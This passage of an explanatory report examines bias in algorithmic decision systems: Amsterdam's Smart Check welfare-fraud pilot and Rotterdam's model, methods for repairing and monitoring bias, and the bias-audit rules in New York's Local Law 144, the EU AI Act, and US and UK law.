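### The live pilot

In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. The pilot lasted from April to July according to the city's register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The city had built the model to flag fewer people than caseworkers had, but it flagged more, and its flags were no more likely to be right. Published accounts conflict on whether caseworkers screened the same applications, so it is unclear how direct that comparison was.

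The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve it. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project instead. He later said he could not have justified continuing with such a biased algorithm. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte, which had approved the project. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as "out of use" but still says the model treats groups more equally than staff do.

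### What outsiders could learn in Rotterdam

Rotterdam used a less cautious model from 2017 to 2021, which the consultancy Accenture helped build. It ranked the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients using 315 inputs, including age, gender, language and caseworkers' comments on appearance. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people. The model's code contained a test for disparities, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

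Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the code and the trained model. Rotterdam refused to hand over the training data, then accidentally included it in the source code of some charts. Such access is rare, as the title *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) suggests. The reporters approached dozens of public bodies, and only Rotterdam gave them this much access.

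Because they had the model, the reporters could run paired tests on everyone in the training data, changing one characteristic at a time. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged. Setting everyone's Dutch to poor instead of good made a flag 2.2 times as likely. Parents were over-represented among high scores by a factor of almost 1.7, but changing only parenthood gave a factor of 1.09, so most of that disparity came from characteristics correlated with having children. A "migrant mother" profile was more than five times as likely to be flagged as the profile of a single Dutch man.

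The training data also included too few young people, which is a likely source of error. Only 52 people in it were under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880. Yet age was the model's most important input, and the model gave young people higher scores.

The reporters did not have the investigations' outcomes, so they could show whom the model flagged but not whom it flagged wrongly. In Amsterdam they had the outcomes, but European data protection law kept the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the reporters' tests and returned totals. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports says it believes this arrangement is the first of its kind. The reporters had to trust those totals, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

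Outsiders can also use published material to test repairs. In a bachelor's thesis, *The Mathematical Validation of AI*, Versluis (2025) used the Rotterdam material to build models similar to the city's and reduced the disparities between 13 profiles. But the data were synthetic and had no fraud labels, so the thesis cannot show whether the altered models would still have found fraud. Rotterdam withdrew its own model in 2021 after changing the variables four times without removing the bias.

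### The options for repair

In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) recommends finding the cause of a disparity before choosing a remedy. A model may make more errors for one group because it has too little data on that group, because the labels are wrong, or because the groups really differ. More data would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the others. Removing an input often achieves little, because other inputs can act as proxies for it.

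Reweighting takes little work because developers only have to retrain the model, but it makes the model less accurate if the original difference between groups was real. Developers also need to know which group each person in the training data belongs to, and European law generally forbids them to process data on ethnicity without a specific exemption. The finished model does not need data on a new applicant's group, so the legal risk is lower than with separate thresholds.

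Developers can instead add a constraint during training. Normally, training looks for the model with the fewest errors. With a constraint, it minimises

prediction error + λ × gap between groups

The developer measures the gap with the chosen fairness measure, trains the model with several values of λ and picks one. A higher λ closes more of the gap but usually makes the model less accurate. The formula doesn't control how the gap closes. If a model wrongly flags 20% of honest people in one group and 10% in another, it can equalise the rates by wrongly flagging more of the second group, which helps nobody. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Weerts says there are "a billion ways" to select men and women equally, many of them unrelated to the reason for wanting equality. The law also requires an organisation to justify any disparity that remains, and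 the organisation may be unable to explain how a complex model produces it.

Group-specific thresholds require no retraining. The developer finds the thresholds that make the chosen measure equal across groups, then applies them to new cases. Suppose Amsterdam had kept 0.56 for Dutch applicants and raised the threshold to 0.62 for everyone else. An application scoring 0.60 would then lead to an investigation only if the applicant was Dutch. The city would have to record every applicant's group, and a flag would no longer mean the same risk for both groups. This option carries the greatest legal risk, because Dutch equal treatment law generally bans using a protected characteristic as an explicit factor in a decision. The law makes an exception for proportionate measures that reduce disadvantages for women or ethnic minorities.

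A more fundamental repair is to change what the model predicts, as the makers of the health-care software did when they stopped predicting cost alone. Smart Check learned which applications staff had considered worth investigating, a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. A better target might be whether a full check finds an error that changes someone's entitlement. To collect that information fairly, the city would have to check a random sample of applicants, including people who had given no cause for suspicion. It would then have to build a new model. The legal risk is lower because the model doesn't treat people differently by group, but a new target can still produce a disparity that the city must justify.

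Withdrawing the system needs little technical work and removes the model's bias, but it brings back whatever process came before, which must also comply with discrimination law. Sometimes a court orders the withdrawal. *The Fall of an Algorithm* includes the case of SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that a court halted for violating human rights, in a ruling Galdón-Clavell dates to 2020.

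In another case in *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a court found that an Idaho formula for disabled people's care budgets was unconstitutional.

None of the 14 data professionals whom Weerts interviewed in the Dutch public sector used the standard mathematical repairs, and several were reluctant to. In October 2020, Goedhart completed a study at the City of Amsterdam, which is described in CBS's *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*. She found that formulas for making algorithms fairer "don't always deliver on their promises", and that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy depends mainly on the quality of the original data.

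### Why a repair can fail in use

A repaired model may meet a different population from the one in its training data. More than half of Amsterdam's training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. Suppose a model catches 70% of the cases that need investigating and wrongly flags 25% of the rest. If half of all cases need investigating, it flags 48% of people, and 74% of those flags are correct. If only 7% do, the same model flags 28% of people, and only 17% of those flags are correct.

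Lighthouse Reports concludes that Smart Check's threshold was probably too low for real applicants. Raising it would have reduced the number of flags, but the low threshold does not explain why the bias changed direction, and nobody has established the cause. The first model's bias may have been weaker among the 2023 applicants, which would have made the correction too large. Staff may also have judged the flagged applications differently once the results had consequences.

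Improving one fairness measure can also worsen another, as expected from the conflict between them. Reweighting narrowed the gap in false positives between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants but widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting by nationality also increased that difference. The city told reporters that its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

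Chance may also have played a part. Suppose the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women and 10% of the men. The women's rate is 22% higher, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six (z = 1.4). If the rates were 24.4% and 20%, the women's rate would still be 22% higher, but chance alone would produce such a gap much less often (z = 2.1).

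Bias against smaller groups is even harder to correct. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that correcting the bias against migrants as a whole could leave a bias against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Estimates for such small groups are so uncertain that a developer who reweighted the data to correct an apparent bias might be adjusting for noise.

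### What to monitor after release

Each of these failures calls for a different check:

| What can go wrong | What to track |
|---|---|
| The applicants change | Each group's share of applications, its scores and how many people the model flags |
| Nobody checks unflagged cases | Outcomes for a random sample of them |
| A repair moves the bias elsewhere | Several error measures, with confidence intervals, for every group, including those the repair ignored |
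| The label changes its meaning | Changes in the law and in staff instructions, and how often two employees agree on the same case |
| Operators treat flags unevenly | How often they follow or override flags for each group |
| The model is no better than staff | Results for a random share of applications that only caseworkers screen |

The auditor should also follow disparities through every stage and over several years, as Galdón-Clavell did in Barcelona. Complaints and successful appeals can point to problems that don't appear in these figures.

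To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 12.2%, an auditor monitoring the model needs about 3,200 people in each group. At the pilot's pace of roughly 1,600 applications in three or four months, collecting 6,400 would take a year or more. The city should therefore decide in advance how long to wait, how large a gap it will tolerate and who has the authority to switch the model off, because without such limits a team can keep asking for more adjustments.

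### Should Amsterdam have continued?

Stopping the pilot returned applicants to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, calls this "a decision to go back to the analog process", with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody tried to correct systematically. A model's threshold is easier to change than a department's habits, and anyone can test the new setting on old cases. The pilot had also uncovered an obvious fault in the threshold, and the further year of testing that de Koning wanted would have given a much clearer picture of the bias.

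The best argument for stopping is that the model put applicants at risk without benefiting them. It led to more investigations and was no better at finding problems. Under Dutch law, as Weerts explains, a selection method is discriminatory if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage and is not effective, so the city could not have used the model's benefits to defend the disparity. Another year of testing would have exposed more people to needless investigations, after the council that represented them had asked the city to stop. De Zwart and the council also objected to the model's purpose, which no repair could change. He asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. In her interview with Cursor, Weerts suggests that preventing fraud may be a better use of the money than running such a model properly.

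Given the pilot's results, the city was right to stop using the model on real applicants. It could have kept testing the model without consequences for anyone, as it had before the pilot, and that would have answered much of de Koning's case. But the effectiveness argument applies only to this version. If a later version found more errors than caseworkers, with fewer investigations and smaller disparities, the remaining objection would be to profiling welfare applicants at all, which is a political question. The caseworkers' bias needs attention either way. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

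## What does the law require of bias audits, and do required audits work?

Amsterdam chose to test Smart Check for bias and to act on the results. New York City has required a yearly bias audit of some hiring software since July 2023, but employers don't have to act on what the audit finds, and few have published one. The European Union has passed broader requirements but postponed most of them to December 2027. US federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the kind of discrimination law these audits are based on.

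### What New York City requires

Local Law 144 covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score, classify or recommend people for a job or promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law applies only if an employer does one of three things with the output:

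- relies on it alone;
- gives it more weight than any other criterion;
- uses it to overrule a conclusion that people or other factors had led to.

An employer that gives the score and the CV equal weight is therefore exempt. The exemption assumes that recruiters give the score only as much weight as company policy specifies. In the simulated hiring experiment, participants could ignore the tool but still largely copied its racial preferences.

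Covered employers must commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary on their website. They must also tell candidates about the tool and how to request a different process or an accommodation. An auditor counts as independent if they had no part in making or using the tool and have no financial stake in the employer or vendor, but either one can pay the auditor's fee.

The audit reports a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. If a tool gives scores instead of recommendations, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this measure can miss bias elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect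 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

The law also leaves out much of what an auditor would want to know:

- **Other groups.** The audit need not cover age, disability or pregnancy. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, cite research which found that industry lobbying helped to keep these out.
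- **Errors.** Nobody has to find out whether the rejected candidates could have done the job, so the audit can't show whether a disparity is justified.
- **Recruiters.** *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules don't say whether to audit the tool alone or the whole decision process around it.
- **Consequences.** The law sets no minimum impact ratio and, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out, imposes no duty on an employer whose audit finds a disparity.

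### How many employers complied?

In *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may still have complied with the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software is covered and doesn't have to disclose its decision. Outsiders therefore can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

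Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, and by November 2024 had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications, though much of that software may not be covered by the law.

Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex. Wright and colleagues had found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. Their 13 distinct reports contained 386 ratios, about 30 each, so a report can easily include a low ratio even when nearly all the others are high.

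### Can readers trust the figures?

Many of the published ratios are less certain than they look, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. For example, if a tool selects 40 of 100 applicants known to be Black and 45% of white applicants, the ratio of the two rates is 0.89. If another 50 applicants did not state their race and all of them were Black, the ratio would be 0.59 if the tool rejected them all (40 of 150 selected) and 1.33 if it selected them all (90 of 150).

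Gerchick and colleagues calculated similar limits for the real audits. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8, but this is unlikely because it assumes every missing applicant belongs to the same group. When they instead assumed that missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure was 28%.

An audit's figures may not describe the employer that publishes them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers and several kinds of job, which is how the disparities at pymetrics disappeared. An employer can publish an audit that includes none of its own applicants. JetBlue, Pfizer, Citizens and Burlington all posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, and the reports seem to contain results from the same analysis. In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which job the tool was for.

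If there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant result, the auditor can use test data, and 16% of the reports were based on it. One audit used scores from a random number generator. Random scores tend to be similar for every group, however biased the actual tool is.

### Who checks the audits?

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this system "ineffective". When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

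Even a working helpline would not have brought in many reports of noncompliance. Applicants often don't know that software assessed them unless the employer tells them, and an employer that has decided it is exempt won't tell them.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some of which involved doubts about the auditors' independence and the data they used. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

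In response, the department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. But it declined to find out why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells these audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement, but their account matches DLA Piper's on the main findings.

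Enforcement may now get tougher. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a division for research and data analysis. Its early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, pricing, and subscriptions. Employers risk penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act treats systems for hiring, credit scoring, welfare, policing and some other uses as high-risk. It places duties on providers, who develop the systems, and deployers, who use them. Three of its articles cover much of what a bias audit examines.

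| Article | Who must act | What they must do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Providers | Examine training and test data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent them | Which fairness measure to use and how large a gap is acceptable |
| 14 | Providers, with deployers supplying the staff | Design the system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of automation bias and override outputs | Whether those people actually catch errors, or treat groups alike |
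| 27 | Public bodies, private firms providing public services, and users of credit-scoring or life and health insurance systems | Before first use, name the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to them and the plans for oversight and complaints | How to find the groups |

An audit should begin by looking for exposed groups, and Article 27 comes closest to requiring this. It would cover a welfare office, but not most private employers that screen CVs.

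Providers and deployers often need data on ethnicity or health to check for bias, but European data protection law restricts its use. The original Act made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, moves this exception from Article 10 to a new Article 4a and extends it to deployers and to other AI systems. A city in Amsterdam's position could now use the exception to test for ethnic bias, but only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not suffice. The organisation must also document why it needed the data, keep it secure and delete it afterwards.

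The organisation must also not let "other parties" access the data, a condition that may hinder independent audits. Read literally, it rules out giving an outside auditor individual records on ethnicity. The auditor might have to write the tests and let the organisation's staff run them, as the reporters did in Amsterdam, and then trust the totals.

The same regulation confirms that the high-risk duties for hiring, credit, welfare and policing will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Lawmakers attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory arrangements. Systems already in use before the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that buys a hiring tool in 2027 could therefore use it for years without the duties applying.

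Even then, the Act will not require an outside bias audit of most of these systems. Providers of hiring, credit and welfare systems will assess their own compliance. Equality bodies will be able to demand the resulting documents, which could help them investigate a complaint but do not replace testing the system.

### Where US law stands

New York's impact ratio comes from federal disparate-impact law, which lets an employer defend a disparity by justifying the practice that caused it. The four-fifths rule is only guidance, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces this law, has called it "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio above 0.8 therefore does not make a tool lawful.

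Federal agencies have mostly stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and the EEOC then gave its staff until the end of September to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. But Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and an executive order can't remove it. Applicants can still sue, as Derek Mobley is suing Workday, though they have to obtain the evidence themselves.

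Colorado planned to go further than New York. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to assess the impact of high-risk systems and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The state postponed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new version drops the duty to prevent discrimination. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that it also drops the impact assessments.

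Colorado's replacement law still requires companies to document automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions and to inform the people affected, who also gain some rights. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Ordinary discrimination law still applies in Colorado, but companies will no longer have to look for bias before someone complains.

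Under California rules in force since October 2025, evidence that an employer tested its software for bias, or failed to, can count in a discrimination case. The rules do not require an audit, but they give employers a reason to do one well, because a court can weigh how thorough it was and what the employer did about the results.

The federal government has also tried to override state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. In the same order, he singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination for criticism. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a draft bill from June 2026 that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. A law like New York's might survive such a bill because it concerns how employers use software rather than AI development.

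Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center has opposed every such move. State laws remain in force unless Congress or a court overrides them. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state rules to outlast November's midterm elections, although a federal standard is possible.

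### The UK's equality duty

Public bodies in Great Britain have a broader obligation under the Equality Act 2010. They must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity in everything they do, including buying software. The duty does not mention AI, audits or impact ratios.

Britain's public sector equality duty can require a public body to test for bias. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the duty in its trial of live face recognition, because the force had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the court held that this did not excuse the force from making its own checks. The duty covers how officers use a system as well as the system itself. Its weakness is that it governs only how a public body makes a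 decision, so a force that properly investigates a disparity may still accept it.

### What standards leave to judgment

Auditors who want more guidance than the law gives can turn to voluntary standards. One of these, IEEE 7003-2024, from the engineers' association IEEE, sets out a process for dealing with bias throughout a system's life. Developers identify the people the system could affect, check whether the data represent them, assess the risks and watch for changes after release. They record this work in a "bias profile", which an auditor can use to trace what they did.

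NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is more general. Its four functions are assigning responsibility (*govern*), describing the context and the risks (*map*), testing for those risks (*measure*), and deciding what to do about them (*manage*). Evaluating fairness and bias is part of *measure*.

Neither document specifies which groups matter most, which fairness measure should determine the result, or how large a disparity is acceptable. These choices are hard to set in a standard for every kind of system, because a missed cardiac arrest and a needless fraud investigation call for different measures. But leaving them open means two auditors can follow the same standard and reach opposite conclusions, and a company can truthfully say it followed a standard while using a biased model.

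*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by practising auditors, borrows from financial auditing, in which the auditor checks a company's claims against criteria fixed in advance. Its criteria for New York cover governance and risk assessment as well as the impact ratios. Fixed criteria make audits more consistent, and checking governance shows whether anyone at the company is responsible for bias. However, someone still has to choose the criteria, and good governance is not evidence that a tool treats applicants fairly.

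### Do required audits change anything?

None of the studies of Local Law 144 measured whether hiring became fairer. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and without version numbers they could not tell whether a ratio had changed because the tool had. The case against the law therefore rests on how it works, but it is strong because an employer can decide that it is exempt, choose and pay its auditor, publish other companies' data, and ignore a bad result.

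Payment gives auditors a reason to be lenient. One auditor in the sample awarded "pass" verdicts even when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed anyone. That may be partly because clients with bad results don't publish them. Firms that sell these audits have criticised the law too. Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, which produced a fifth of the reports. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists problems with the law's data, its metrics and the groups it covers. Both companies might gain from a law that required more auditing, but independent researchers found many of the same faults.

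Supporters of disclosure can reply that even these poor audits gave outsiders information to check that they would not have had without the law. Researchers used the published applicant numbers to show how few American Indian and Alaska Native women apply through RippleMatch. The Comptroller could find 17 potential violations because the companies had posted their reports.

Weak disclosure also has drawbacks. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", though the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. Applicants who believe such a claim are worse informed than if they had read nothing. Companies may also keep their more revealing tests secret, as Workday has. DLA Piper suggests that employers have lawyers conduct a "privileged review" of their existing audits. Publication still seems worth keeping, because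 outsiders can expose a misleading report but can do little if none is published.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public register of audits that keeps old versions, and they want audits to report results at the thresholds employers actually use. They also want auditors to have more access, for example through an interface that lets them run any test without copying the model. Researchers need access as well. Pymetrics shared its records with researchers, but a vendor that expects unfavorable results can refuse. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives approved researchers a legal way to get some data from the largest online platforms, but it does not cover hiring software.

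Accrediting auditors would help exclude incompetent ones, and an agency could withdraw accreditation from those who approve random numbers. But an employer could still shop around among accredited firms for the most lenient. To prevent that, the agency could assign the auditor and bill the employer.

Improving the quality of auditors would not affect employers that never commission an audit. The city could require every employer that uses hiring software to file either an audit or a short statement explaining why it is exempt. The department could check a sample of those statements against how recruiters use the scores.
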